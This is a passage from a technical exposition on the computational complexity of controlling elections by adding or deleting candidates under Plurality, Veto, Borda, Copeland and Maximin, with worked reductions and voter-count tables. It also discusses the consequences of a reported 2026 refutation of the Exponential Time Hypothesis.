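| 2 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 33 | 9 |
| 5 | 135 | 25 |
| 10 | 1,020 | 100 |
| 20 | 8,040 | 400 |

The election has at most N² + 2 candidates, so expressing a running time in N instead of m at most roughly doubles the exponent. Since h is about the cube root of n, an algorithm for control that takes f(n)·m^(o(n^(1/3))) steps would find cliques in f(h)·N^(o(h)) steps, which ETH rules out. This reduction does not rule out an algorithm whose exponent grows like the square root of n.

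Even assuming ETH, a wide gap therefore remained between the proven limit and the known algorithms, whose exponents grow in proportion to n. The table also shows that the reduction implies little about small committees. With 33 voters it encodes only the search for three vertices joined to each other by edges, which takes at most about N³ steps, and with ten voters it can't encode even the search for a single edge.

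### After the refutation

In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted ETH by finding an algorithm for 3-SAT that runs in 2^(O(s·log log s/√(log s))) time, up to polynomial factors. The exponent is eventually smaller than any fixed fraction of s, so no constant c satisfies the hypothesis. The algorithm also counts the solutions.

An internal Claude model independently found another such algorithm. According to Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model found the algorithm's core on 16 October with no human input. Both results have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

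The lower bounds for cliques and control that relied on ETH are no longer supported. They may still be true, since false hypotheses can have true consequences, as Computational Complexity points out. The new algorithm doesn't automatically make other hard problems easier. Fortnow gives the example of Subset Sum, whose translation into 3-SAT creates too many variables for the algorithm to help.

Clique has a similar problem. The usual translation uses at least one variable for each vertex, so the running time would be nearly exponential in N. For small h, trying all sets of h vertices is far faster.

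The W[1]-hardness of adding candidates does not depend on ETH, because the proof is a reduction from Multi-Coloured Clique. It rules out a fixed-parameter algorithm only if FPT ≠ W[1]. Bottesch (2018), in *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability*, explains that if FPT = W[1], then 3-SAT has a subexponential algorithm and ETH is false. Nobody has proved the converse, so FPT ≠ W[1] can still be true even though ETH is known to be false.

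Bottesch also mentions the class M[1], which lies between FPT and W[1]. ETH is equivalent to FPT ≠ M[1], so the refutation implies M[1] = FPT. It is still open whether W[1] is larger than M[1]. Before the refutation, Bottesch took the similarities between the two classes as a sign that FPT ≠ W[1] was nearly as strong a claim as ETH. Those similarities are now a reason to be somewhat less confident in FPT ≠ W[1], but they aren't evidence that Clique has a fast algorithm.

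The assumption that FPT ≠ W[1] does little to show how fast the degree must grow. In *ETH and SETH lower bounds*, slides for a summer school, Pilipczuk (2017) remarks that it seems too weak to separate running times such as N^(O(log h)), N^(O(√h)) and N^(O(h)). Chen, Chor and colleagues note that a W[1]-hard problem could have an algorithm that takes N^(log log h) steps, which would still be practical for moderately small h. With logarithms to base 2, log log h is less than five even when h is a million.

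Such problems exist, and Chen, Chor and colleagues say that redefining the parameter is enough to construct one. For example, Clique stays W[1]-hard when the parameter is q = 2^(2^h) instead of the clique size h, since q depends only on h. But trying every set of h vertices takes about N^h steps, which equals N^(log log q).

The reduction to control also increases the parameter, but only from h to h³ + 2h. If FPT ≠ W[1], the W[1]-hardness of adding candidates under Plurality therefore rules out a polynomial running time with the same degree for every number of voters. It does not rule out a degree that grows very slowly with the number of voters.

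The refutation also makes no difference to the 3-SAT problems that computers can solve today. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before the new algorithm does anything other than exhaustive search. The algorithm in the main text needs an input with at least 2^(10^10) variables, and a version in an appendix needs 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any input that fits in a computer's memory, both versions try all the possibilities.

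## Deleting candidates under Veto: why the Plurality method fails

Under Plurality, the problem of making p win is W[1]-hard when the controller adds candidates but FPT when she deletes them. Under Veto, both problems are W[1]-hard. This difference surprised Chen and colleagues because the two rules are so similar, and because candidate control is NP-complete under both when there are many voters.

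In weighted coalitional manipulation, a group of voters whose ballots have different weights coordinate their votes to help p. This was already known to be easy under Plurality, since they all vote for p, but NP-complete under Veto, because they have to divide their vetoes so that every rival gets enough. Deleting candidates under Veto is hard for a similar reason.

### The step that breaks

When the controller deletes a candidate, each voter who ranked it first gives her Plurality point to her next choice, and each voter who ranked it last vetoes the candidate just above it. So no remaining candidate loses points under Plurality or vetoes under Veto.

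Under Plurality, p wins if no rival has more points than p. Deleting other candidates never lowers a rival's points, so the controller must delete any rival that has too many. Under Veto, p wins if no rival has fewer vetoes than p. A rival with too few vetoes may gain some as other candidates are deleted, so the controller may be able to keep it.

In the following election, she may delete one candidate.

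| Voter | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | a | b | x | p |
| v2 | p | b | a | x |
| v3 | p | a | b | x |

The next table shows the number of vetoes after various deletions.

| Deleted | p | a | b | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| a | 1 | – | 0 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 0 | – | 2 |
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| a and b | 1 | – | – | 2 |

An algorithm modelled on the one for Plurality would guess which voters will veto p. The correct guess is v1 alone, which gives p one veto. The algorithm would then delete every rival with fewer vetoes, which means both a and b, and exceed the budget. The only solution with one deletion removes x, the candidate with the most vetoes, even though p already beats it. The two vetoes against x pass to a and b, one each, so neither has fewer vetoes than p.

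This works only because v2 and v3 disagree about a and b. If v3 also ranked b above a, both voters would veto a, b would still have no vetoes, and the controller would need to delete two candidates. The guess that only v1 will veto p is correct in both elections, so it cannot determine which candidates to delete.

### Choosing whom to keep

If nobody vetoes p, then p already wins. Otherwise p has v vetoes, and deleting other candidates cannot reduce that number, so p wins only if every other remaining candidate also has at least v. The n voters cast only n vetoes in total, so at most n/v candidates can remain, including p.

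The controller must therefore be able to delete very many candidates. If one member of a committee of five vetoes p, and p is not yet a winner, she must delete at least 195 of 200 applicants. It is easier to think of her as choosing a few candidates to keep.

An algorithm can try every set of at most n/v − 1 rivals to keep. With ten voters, 200 candidates and one veto against p, this takes about 75 years at a billion steps a second. That is far less than the 6.5 billion years needed to guess whom each voter will veto, but still impractical. With two vetoes against p, at most four rivals can remain, and the search takes about two minutes.

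Guessing which voters will veto the same candidate leads to the same difficulty as adding candidates under Plurality. Each group of voters needs a candidate to veto, and finding candidates who are all compatible with one another again means finding a clique.

### Sharing the vetoes evenly

Chen and colleagues prove that constructive control by deleting candidates under Veto is W[1]-hard with another reduction from Multi-Coloured Clique. The election again has a candidate for each vertex of the network and two for each edge, but now all of them stand from the start, along with p. The controller is meant to delete every candidate except p and those that represent a clique.

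A clique with h colours has h vertex candidates and H = h(h − 1) edge candidates, so H + h + 1 candidates should remain, counting p. The election has 2H(H + h + 1) voters, and 2H of them rank p last. By the argument above, p can win only if at most H + h + 1 candidates remain, and the budget does not allow the controller to leave fewer. So exactly H + h + 1 candidates must remain, with exactly 2H vetoes each.

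For h = 3, there are 120 voters, and ten candidates must share their vetoes evenly, 12 each. The voters fall into four groups.

| Voters | Total | Candidates they rank below p | Whom they veto if a clique remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for each colour | 30 | Vertices of that colour | The remaining vertex |
| 11 for each ordered pair of colours | 66 | Edge candidates between the two colours | One of the two remaining edge candidates |
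| 2 for each ordered pair of colours | 12 | Vertices of the first colour and their edges to the second | One vetoes the vertex, the other the edge candidate |
| 12 others | 12 | Nobody | p |

Each remaining vertex candidate gets 10 vetoes from the first group and two from the third. Each edge candidate gets 11 from the second group and one from the third.

If the remaining candidates do not form a clique, one candidate gets too many vetoes and another gets too few. For the six-vertex network from the previous section, the election has 19 candidates and the controller may delete nine. Suppose she keeps the vertex r2 instead of r1, along with g2 and b2. The only edge between red and blue joins r1 to b2, so she has to keep its two candidates, r1b2 and b2r1. Both voters in the third group for red and blue then veto r2. This gives r2 13 vetoes and leaves r1b2 with 11, so p, with 12, loses to r1b2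 by one veto.

The number of voters grows quickly with the size of the clique. Ten colours require 18,180 voters, compared with 1,020 for adding candidates under Plurality. The proof therefore gives little information about elections with only 10 or 20 voters.

Such jumps from FPT to W[1]-hard also occur outside voting. *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Siam, 2026) gives an FPT algorithm for finding a few variables in a logical formula such that, however their values are set, the remaining formula has a tree-like structure. The problem becomes W[1]-hard if the remaining structure is allowed to be slightly more complicated.

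### Keeping a candidate from winning under Veto

The destructive problem is much easier, because d loses as soon as one other candidate has fewer vetoes. It does not matter how the rest share theirs. The algorithm does the following for each set V' of voters:

1. For each voter in V', delete every candidate she ranks below d.
2. If some remaining candidate now has fewer vetoes than d, and there were at most k deletions, answer yes.

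Step 1 makes everyone in V' veto d. In the example with v1, v2 and v3, suppose the controller wants to stop a. For the guess {v2, v3}, the algorithm deletes x, whom both voters rank below a, and b, whom v3 ranks below a. Then a has two vetoes and p has one, so a loses. One deletion would not be enough. Deleting only x gives a, b and p one veto each, so a still wins in the tie.

The algorithm is correct for much the same reason as the Plurality one. If deleting some set D stops d, then on the guess that matches D the algorithm deletes only members of D. It may stop before deleting all of D, but by then d has all the vetoes it would get from deleting D, and deleting the rest could only add vetoes to its rivals.

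This last step does not work for the constructive problem, because deleting the rest of D may be what gives some other rival enough vetoes for p to win.

Chen and colleagues give the running time as O(m·n·2^n). They also guess a challenger at the start, which would multiply the time by m, but the guess is unnecessary because the algorithm can compare d with all the remaining candidates at once. With 20 voters and 200 candidates, it takes about four seconds. The Plurality algorithm takes about 14 minutes because it has to fix the challenger before choosing whom to delete.

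### Adding candidates and the TrueVeto rule

For adding candidates, Plurality and Veto are mirror images. Chen and colleagues prove that constructive control by adding candidates is W[1]-hard under Veto by taking the election from their Plurality proof, swapping p and d on every ballot, and then reversing the ballots. At the start, all but h of the voters veto p. The added candidates must take over these vetoes so that every candidate ends up with exactly h.

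Chen and colleagues find this result intriguing because a small change to the rule makes the problem FPT. Under a rule they call TrueVeto, a candidate wins if no voter ranks it last, so there may be several winners or none.

To make p win under TrueVeto, the controller must add at least one newcomer ranked below p by each voter who currently vetoes p; different voters may be covered by different newcomers. Suppose that voters 1, 2 and 3 veto p. Voters 1 and 2 rank newcomer x below p, voters 2 and 3 rank y below p, and only voter 3 ranks z below p. Adding x with either y or z works, but no single newcomer is enough.

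This is the Set Cover problem, in which we must choose a few sets that together contain every element. Here the elements are the voters who veto p, and each newcomer stands for the set of voters who rank it below p. Set Cover is NP-complete, but when there are few elements, we can solve it using a table with one entry for each subset of them, which is at most 2^n entries for n voters. The algorithm is much like the one for stopping d by adding candidates under Plurality, and it does not need to track how many vetoes each newcomer gets.

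When an election has more candidates than voters, at least one candidate has no vetoes, so Veto and TrueVeto have the same winners. An algorithm for Veto can therefore start by checking whether the controller can leave p with no vetoes. If she can, the answer is yes. Otherwise, p must win with at least one veto, so the final election has at most n candidates.

The problem is hard only in this second case, where the controller has to pick a few newcomers from a large pool and balance their vetoes. In the reduction with h = 3, the final election has only 11 candidates and 33 voters.

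Adding applicants to help p is therefore FPT under Veto if, for example, a committee of five already has ten applicants on its shortlist. The W[1]-hard case arises only when the shortlist has no more applicants than the committee has members, and many rejected applicants could be added back.

The deletion problem is even easier under TrueVeto. Deleting candidates never removes a veto, so a controller cannot make a losing p win. Under ordinary Veto the controller can, but only by reducing the election to at most n candidates.

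### When voters approve several candidates

Deleting candidates to make p win is also W[1]-hard under t-Approval for every fixed t ≥ 2, but the Plurality method fails here for a different reason than under Veto. Rivals with too many points must still be deleted, but guessing that a voter will approve p does not determine which of the candidates she prefers to p should stay.

The hardness proof by Chen and colleagues forces the controller to make this choice. It adds a long list of blockers, more than the controller could delete. For each colour, one voter ranks all the vertices of that colour first, then p, then the blockers. There are three possibilities for this voter's ballot:

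- If two or more of the vertices remain, p gets no point from her.
- If exactly one remains, she approves that vertex and p.
- If none remains, she approves p and a blocker.

For three colours, the election has 210 voters. At least two blockers always have 21 points, and p can reach 21 only by winning every point it can. So p does not win if it loses this voter's point or if a leading blocker gains one. The controller must therefore keep exactly one vertex of each colour. Similar voters force her to keep exactly one edge candidate for each ordered pair of colours, and further voters ensure that these edges join the chosen vertices.

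For larger t, Chen and colleagues give each voter t − 2 extra candidates of her own, whom she ranks first, leaving two approvals for the other candidates. To keep the controller from deleting these extra candidates, the proof adds voters who would approve a blocker in their place, and that extra point would put the blocker out of p's reach. A similar construction extends the Veto result to t-Veto, with extra candidates at the bottom of the rankings to take the other t − 1 vetoes.

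## Borda, Copeland and Maximin: hard with ten to twenty-six voters

Under t-Approval and t-Veto, each voter gives points or vetoes to only a few candidates, so guessing solves every control problem in polynomial time when the number of voters is fixed. Borda, Copeland and Maximin instead use each voter's whole ranking. Under Borda and Copeland, adding or deleting candidates to make p win is para-NP-hard, meaning NP-hard even for some constant number of voters. Under Maximin, adding candidates to make p win is also para-NP-hard.

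### Three rules that use the whole ranking

All three rules depend only on head-to-head contests. Let N(a, b) be the number of voters who prefer a to b.

- **Borda.** A candidate's score is the sum of N(a, b) over all rivals b. Equivalently, each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate she ranks lower.
- **Copeland.** A candidate gets one point for each rival she beats head to head and α points for each tie, where α is a fixed number from 0 to 1.
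- **Maximin.** A candidate's score is the smallest of the numbers N(a, b), which is her support in her worst contest.

Copeland with α = 1 is also called Llull's rule. According to Faliszewski and colleagues, Ramon Llull proposed a system of this kind in the thirteenth century for choosing popes and leaders of monastic orders.

The next table shows the contests and scores in the five-voter election from the first section. Each row gives the number of voters who prefer its candidate to each of the others.

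| | p | a | b | d | Borda | Copeland | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| a | 2 | – | 4 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| b | 2 | 1 | – | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 6 | 0 | 2 |

Under Copeland and Maximin, p wins alone. Under Borda, p ties with a, because a's 4–1 win over b counts for more than a narrow one.

### Why guessing fails

Each voter contributes only one name to the result under Plurality, but her whole ranking of the remaining candidates under Borda. If the controller can delete any subset of 199 rivals, even a single voter has 2^199 possible rankings, one for each set of remaining candidates.

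A smaller guess doesn't help much. An algorithm could guess how many points p will get from each voter, which takes at most m^n guesses. This fixes how many candidates end up below p on each ballot, but not which ones, and the rivals' scores depend on that choice.

Unlike under Plurality, having few voters also doesn't limit how many candidates matter. Under Borda, almost every candidate has points, and adding or removing a candidate changes the scores of the others.

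These are only reasons why the obvious guesses fail. The hardness proofs show that no cleverer guess can work either, unless P = NP.

### Encoding a network in ten votes

Chen and colleagues prove that deleting candidates under Borda is NP-hard with ten voters. They start from Vertex Cover, the problem of choosing at most h vertices that together touch every edge of a network. This problem is NP-hard even when every vertex has exactly three edges.

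The election has a candidate for each vertex, a candidate for each edge, the favourite p and a dummy candidate d. The controller may delete h candidates.

The proof relies on pairs of voters with almost opposite rankings. Two voters with exactly opposite rankings together give every candidate the same number of points. Small departures from this pattern can give chosen candidates a point more or less.

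Chen and colleagues use a theorem by Vizing to encode the edges. If every vertex has three edges, four colours are enough to colour the edges so that no two edges of the same colour share a vertex. The edges of each colour therefore form a matching. Chen and colleagues encode each matching with two voters, so they use eight voters in total for the edges.

Their example is a network with six vertices and nine edges. It consists of two triangles, ABC and XYZ, joined by the edges AX, BY and CZ. The four matchings are {AX, BC, YZ}, {BY, CZ}, {AB, XY} and {AC, XZ}. The two voters for {BY, CZ} have these rankings:

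- BY, B, Y, CZ, C, Z, the other seven edges, A, X, d, p
- p, d, X, A, the other seven edges in reverse, CZ, Z, C, BY, Y, B

These rankings are opposite except that both voters place BY above B and Y, and CZ above C and Z. Each of these edges therefore gets two points more than it would from exactly opposite votes, and each endpoint gets one point less. The construction needs a matching because each vertex must be next to its edge in the ranking, which is possible for only one edge at a time.

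The last two voters disagree about everything except that both prefer p to d. This gives p one extra point and costs d one.

With 17 candidates, five pairs of exactly opposite votes would give everyone 80 points. The table shows the actual scores before and after the controller deletes A, B, Y and Z, which together cover all nine edges.

| Candidate | At the start | After the deletions |
|---|---|---|
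| Edges that lose one end | 82 | 61 |
| Edges that lose both ends | 82 | 60 |
| p | 81 | 61 |
| d | 79 | 59 |
| C and X | 77 | 57 |

Every edge candidate starts one point ahead of p. When the controller deletes a vertex candidate, each remaining candidate loses one point for every voter who preferred it to that vertex. Each of the three edges at the vertex loses six points, and every other candidate, including p, loses five. An edge is therefore level with p once one of its endpoints is deleted. The vertices and d start behind p and never catch up.

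Other deletions are no better. Deleting d lowers p's score by six points and everyone else's by five. Deleting an edge candidate removes one rival, but deleting the candidate for one of the edge's endpoints instead makes that edge candidate tie with p, and may do the same for two more. So p can win with h deletions exactly when h vertices cover all the edges.

### Copeland and Maximin

Chen and colleagues use the same method for four more problems.

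| Problem, with p as the favourite | Voters |
|---|---|
| Borda, deleting | 10 |
| Borda, adding | 10 |
| Maximin, adding | 10 |
| Copeland, adding | 20 |
| Copeland, deleting | 26 |

The Copeland bounds hold for every α. Betzler and Uhlmann had already proved hardness with a constant number of voters for α = 0 and α = 1. For Llull's rule, they treated deletion as a problem on directed graphs. *Graph and Election Problems Parameterized by Feedback Set Numbers* (2011) explains that a candidate's Llull score depends only on how many candidates beat her. If each candidate is a point and an arrow runs from the winner of each contest to the loser, the controller has to delete points until no other point has fewer incoming arrows than p.

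The Copeland proof for deletion again gives each edge candidate one point more than p at the start. An edge candidate beats its two endpoints and loses to all other vertices, while p loses to every vertex. Deleting a vertex therefore leaves p's score unchanged and takes one point from each edge at that vertex. P and the edge candidates all beat a large group of dummy candidates, so no other candidate can win.

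In control by adding candidates, each candidate the controller can add represents a vertex. Under Copeland, p beats every vertex candidate, while each edge candidate beats all of them except its endpoints. Each edge candidate starts one point ahead of p, so it stays ahead until the controller adds one of its endpoints.

Copeland needs more voters because it ignores the size of a win. The votes must make a vertex win against some edges and lose to others, so the matchings must outweigh an opposite majority that holds everywhere else. Chen and colleagues do this with two copies of each matching voter.

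The paper's votes for Maximin do not quite work as printed. Each vertex should beat its own edges by two votes, so that adding the vertex lowers those edges' scores. The eight matching voters give it this lead, but the last two voters both rank all edges above all vertices, which cancels that lead. Adding a vertex therefore leaves the edges' scores unchanged. The theorem is still true, and a different set of votes, given below, proves it with only six voters.

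### Stopping a candidate is easy

Under all three rules, a controller who only wants to keep d from winning can find the best additions or deletions in polynomial time, however many voters there are.

For Borda, guessing the challenger r who will finish ahead of d is enough. The lead of r over d is the sum of one term for their head-to-head contest, N(r, d) − N(d, r), and one term for each other candidate c, N(r, c) − N(d, c). Adding or deleting c changes only c's term, so the controller can add the newcomers with the largest positive terms or delete the candidates with the most negative ones.

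Suppose she wants to stop a, who is tied with p in the five-voter election. With p as the challenger, the contest between p and a contributes 1 to p's lead, b contributes 3 − 4 = −1 and d contributes 3 − 3 = 0. Deleting b removes the −1, so p wins by six points to five.

The same method works for Copeland, using the points from each contest instead of the number of voters. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) gives algorithms for adding and deleting, which Faliszewski and colleagues combine into one that does both at once.

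The method does not carry over to making p win, because a deletion that helps p against one rival may do nothing against another.

A candidate's Maximin score is their worst result in any head-to-head contest, not a sum, so adding a candidate never raises anyone else's score. Faliszewski and colleagues use this to show that if the controller can stop d from winning by adding candidates, she can do it by adding at most two.

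Suppose d does not win after some candidates are added. Then some candidate r has a higher score than d. Let z be a candidate against whom d does worst, so d's score is N(d, z). Now remove all the added candidates except r and z, either of whom may have been registered already. The score of d stays the same because z is still there, and the score of r cannot fall. So r still has a higher score than d.

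The controller may need both. Suppose d and x are registered, c and z are not, and nine voters rank d, x and z as follows.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | d, x, z |
| 3 | x, z, d |
| 3 | z, d, x |

Four of the nine rank c above all the others, and the other five rank c below them. The Maximin scores are:

| Added | d | x | z | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 3 | – | – |
| z | 3 | 3 | 3 | – |
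| c | 5 | 3 | – | 4 |
| z and c | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Adding z brings d's score down to three, but nobody has more than that until c joins too.

With 200 unregistered candidates, there are only 20,101 sets of at most two to try. For deletion, the algorithm also guesses r and z, and keeps both in the election. It then deletes the candidates against whom r does worst, as far as the budget allows. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (2026) uses a similar pair of guesses for elections in which parties choose their candidates.

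### Deleting candidates under Maximin

Maximin is also the only one of the three rules under which the controller can efficiently make p win by deleting candidates. The algorithm by Faliszewski and colleagues resembles the one for Plurality, but it guesses only a single number, the score s that p will have at the end. With ties counting as wins, it works like this for each possible s:

1. Delete every candidate c with N(p, c) < s.
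2. While some rival has a score above s, delete that rival.
3. If there were at most k deletions, answer yes.

Step 1 is necessary because any such candidate would keep p's score below s. Step 2 is necessary because deleting other candidates never lowers a rival's score, which is also why the Plurality algorithm works.

In the nine-voter election used earlier for the Schulze rule, a beats b by 7–2, b beats c by 6–3 and c beats a by 5–4. The Maximin scores are four for a, two for b and three for c, so a wins. A controller who wants c to win has two values of s to try. For s = 3, the algorithm deletes a, whose score is too high, and then b, who beats c by 6–3. For s = 5, it deletes only b, and c beats a by 5–4.

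Unlike under Plurality, guessing p's final score s is enough here, because whether a candidate holds p's score below s depends only on her head-to-head contest with p, not on who else is standing. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time.

Adding candidates is harder because the controller again has to choose which ones. Each newcomer may lower the scores of only some of p's rivals, so she has to find a small group that together lowers every rival's score. This difficulty disappears if she may add as many as she likes. Faliszewski and colleagues show that she can then add everyone and remove the newcomers who keep p from winning.

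### When even finding the winner is hard

Winners under Borda, Copeland and Maximin can be computed quickly, so the hardness of control comes entirely from choosing the candidates. For some other rules, even finding the winner is hard. Control is then at least as hard, because control with a budget of zero means deciding whether p already wins.

Older proofs of this kind needed many voters. They build an election whose head-to-head results match a given network of arrows, and for some networks of m candidates this takes on the order of m/log m voters. It was therefore unclear whether the rules were still hard with few voters, as when a few search engines rank many pages. Brandt and colleagues took up this question in 2013, and Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues treated it more fully in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017). They found that the networks in the existing proofs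 can be produced with at most 11 voters.

| Rule | How it chooses | NP-hard from |
|---|---|---|
| Banks set | Top candidates of the largest possible groups without cycles | 5 voters (odd numbers only) |
| Slater | Top of a ranking that contradicts the fewest head-to-head results | 7 voters |
| Kemeny | The ranking that disagrees least with the voters | 4 voters (even), 7 voters (odd) |
| Ranked pairs | Winners under any way of breaking ties | 8 voters (even), 11 voters (odd) |

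In the row for the Banks set, "largest possible" means that adding any other candidate to the group would create a cycle. Ranked pairs is hard only in the version shown here, where a candidate wins if some way of breaking ties makes her win. With a fixed tie-breaking rule, its winner is quick to compute.

The proof for Kemeny's rule with four voters is the simplest. It goes back to Dwork and colleagues (2001), and Bachmeier and colleagues give a short version. Finding the best ranking amounts to removing as few arrows as possible from a network so that no cycle is left. The proof places a new point in the middle of every arrow, splitting it into two halves. The first halves form separate stars, each with an original point at its centre, and so do the second halves. Two voters can produce any collection of separate stars, with ties in all other contests, so four voters can produce the whole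 network.

### Fewer voters for control

Stars also reduce the number of voters in the control proofs. To make each edge candidate beat its two ends, Chen and colleagues split the edges into four matchings and use a pair of votes for each, eight in total. If we instead call one end of each edge its first end and the other its second, the edges and their first ends form separate stars, as do the edges and their second ends. Each of these two sets of stars needs only one pair of votes, so four votes are enough.

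For deletion under Borda, we can also drop the last two voters by having both voters in one of these pairs rank p above d. Here are all four votes for a triangle with vertices A, B and C.

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | AB, A, BC, B, CA, C, p, d |
| 2 | p, d, CA, C, BC, B, AB, A |
| 3 | CA, A, AB, B, BC, C, d, p |
| 4 | p, d, BC, C, AB, B, CA, A |

Voters 1 and 2 agree only in ranking each edge above its first end and p above d. Voters 3 and 4 agree only in ranking each edge above its second end. If the votes in each pair were exactly opposite, every candidate would get 14 points. Instead, each edge gets 16, because it gains one point for each of its ends, and p gets 15.

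After any deletions, each remaining edge scores one point above this common level for each of its remaining ends, and p scores one point above it as long as d remains. So p wins exactly when every remaining edge has lost at least one end. In the triangle, deleting only A leaves BC ahead of p by 14 points to 13, while deleting both A and B leaves p tied with BC and CA at 11 points, which counts as a win.

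The argument works for any network, so deleting candidates under Borda is NP-hard with only four voters. The argument does not settle the problem for two or three voters.

In the reduction for adding candidates under Maximin, the registered candidates are p, a dummy z and one candidate for each edge. The unregistered candidates correspond to the vertices. Six voters can produce the following results.

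| Contest | Result |
|---|---|
| Each vertex against its own edges | 4–2 |
| Each edge against p | 4–2 |
| p against z | 4–2 |
| z against each vertex | 4–2 |
| All others | 3–3 |

The first four voters form two pairs. The first pair places each vertex directly above the edges that have it as their first end, and the second pair does the same for second ends. Both voters in one of these pairs also rank p above z. The fifth voter ranks the edges first, then p, z and the vertices. The sixth ranks z first, then the vertices, the edges and p, with the vertices and the edges each in the opposite order.

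Here p, z and every vertex have a Maximin score of two. Each edge has a score of three, which drops to two once one of its endpoints is added. So p wins exactly when the added vertices cover all the edges.

In the remaining proofs, the two pairs of star voters replace the four pairs of matching voters, and the other votes do not change.

| Problem | Chen and colleagues | With stars |
|---|---|---|
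| Borda, deleting | 10 | 4 |
| Borda, adding | 10 | 6 |
| Maximin, adding | 10 | 6 |
| Copeland, adding | 20 | 12 |
| Copeland, deleting | 26 | 18 |

Each problem is also hard for every larger even number of voters, because two extra voters with opposite rankings never change who wins.

These numbers are high for a hiring committee, one of the examples that motivated the parameter. Four to six members is an ordinary size, ten is large, and 26 is rare. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues still cited Chen and colleagues for the hardness of Borda control with few voters and gave no lower number. *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (Schlotter and Cechlárová, 2025) proves that the related problem of choosing party nominees is hard with three voters under Copeland and four under Maximin.

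## Adding and deleting candidates in groups: hard with a single voter

In the problems so far, the controller adds or deletes candidates one at a time. A hiring committee cannot always do that, because if it drops an applicant for having only three publications, it must also drop everyone else with three or fewer. Similarly, friends who reject a hotel as too expensive should also reject every hotel that costs more.

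Chen and colleagues model this by giving each candidate a bundle, a set of candidates that always includes the candidate itself. When the controller adds or deletes a candidate, the whole bundle joins or leaves the election. Either action uses only one unit of the budget k. Bundles may overlap, but adding or deleting one does not trigger another. If a's bundle contains b, deleting a removes b but not the candidates that are only in b's bundle.

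*Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* (Bulteau, Chen and colleagues, 2014) introduced bundles for adding voters. For example, a campaign might pay a speaker who persuades a whole group to turn out. With few voters, the problem remains easy even with bundles, because an algorithm can try all 2^n subsets of the n voters. Bundling candidates instead makes the problem hard even with a single voter.

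Even these are easy to handle if they all come from one criterion. Suppose each applicant's bundle consists of everyone with at most as many publications as that applicant. Deleting several applicants then has the same effect as deleting only the one with the most publications, so with 200 applicants there are at most 200 outcomes to compare. With two criteria, such as publications and teaching experience, there are at most 200² = 40,000 pairs of cut-offs. But in the model, bundles need not come from shared criteria and can be arbitrary sets, which the hardness proofs rely on.

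### One voter is enough

Chen and colleagues prove that making p win by deleting bundles is NP-hard with a single voter. The proof works for every rule under which a candidate whom all voters rank first is the only winner, including Plurality, Borda, Copeland and Maximin.

The proof starts from Set Cover, which asks whether some h of the given sets together contain every element. The candidates in the election are p, one candidate for each element and one for each set. A set candidate's bundle contains that candidate and the candidates for the set's elements, while every other candidate's bundle contains only that candidate. The voter ranks the element candidates first, then p, then the set candidates, and the controller may delete h bundles.

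With one voter, p wins exactly when no element remains. If h sets cover all the elements, deleting those sets makes p win. Conversely, suppose p wins after at most h deletions. We can assume every element is in some set, since otherwise no cover exists. If the controller deleted an element directly, she could have deleted a set that contains it instead, without using more deletions. After all such swaps, she has deleted at most h sets and nothing else, so these sets must cover every element.

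Take four elements and the sets A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} and C = {3, 4}, with a budget of two. The voter's ranking is 1, 2, 3, 4, p, A, B, C.

| Deleted | Elements removed | Who remains, in order | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1, 2, 3 | 4, p, C | 4 |
| B and C | 2, 3, 4 | 1, p, A | 1 |
| A and C | 1, 2, 3, 4 | p, B | p |

Without bundles, the controller would have to delete four candidates to make p win and would have no choices. Deleting two bundles is enough, but a controller who starts with B has to delete all three.

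Under Plurality, we can only guess that this voter will vote for p or that she will not. Only the first guess can help p, and it determines exactly which candidates must be deleted. The original Plurality algorithm could simply count those candidates to find the number of deletions needed. Now the algorithm has to find the smallest collection of bundles that removes them all, and knowing more about the vote doesn't make that easier.

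Deleting bundles is also W[2]-hard in the budget k, even with one voter, because the proof sets k = h and Set Cover is W[2]-complete with h as the parameter. Set Cover is a restatement of the problem about red and blue points from the amendment procedure.

Under TrueVeto, Set Cover was easy with few voters because its elements were voters. Here the elements are candidates, and a single voter can rank hundreds of them above p.

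The other rules need small changes. For t-Approval, Chen and colleagues put t − 1 extra candidates at the top of the ranking, which leaves one approval for p to gain. Under Veto, a single voter elects everyone except the candidate she ranks last. Chen and colleagues therefore rank p last, so p wins only if nobody else is left. They also add a candidate z whose bundle contains all the set candidates, and raise the budget to h + 1. The controller must delete z, which removes the set candidates but not their elements, and must still choose h sets that cover the elements.

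### Why overlap matters

Under Plurality, deleting candidates is no longer hard if the bundles are disjoint, meaning that each candidate belongs to only one bundle. The controller deletes a whole bundle at a time, so the candidates who must go determine which bundles to delete.

When the groups are disjoint, the Plurality algorithm can be adapted to delete whole groups instead of single candidates. For each guess of p's supporters, it deletes the group of every candidate whom a supporter prefers to p, then the group of any rival with too many votes. It rejects the guess if p is in one of these groups. The earlier proof still holds because a solution that removes a candidate must remove that candidate's whole group. Deleting disjoint groups to make p win is therefore FPT in n.

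Chen and colleagues mention a model in which each candidate has one label and the controller acts on all candidates with the same label. They suspect it might be much simpler than their own model, and note that their hardness proofs do not apply to it.

Kellerhals and colleagues found a related difference for bundles of voters under Plurality, where the number of voters is unlimited. With disjoint bundles, keeping d from winning takes polynomial time, but making p win is W[1]-hard in k for adding voters and W[2]-hard in k for deleting them. With overlapping bundles, the destructive problems are also W[2]-hard in k, even with two candidates.

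### Stopping a candidate by deleting bundles

Under every rule Chen and colleagues considered, stopping d is at worst FPT without bundles, but doing so by deleting candidates becomes NP-hard for a constant number of voters when candidates are bundled.

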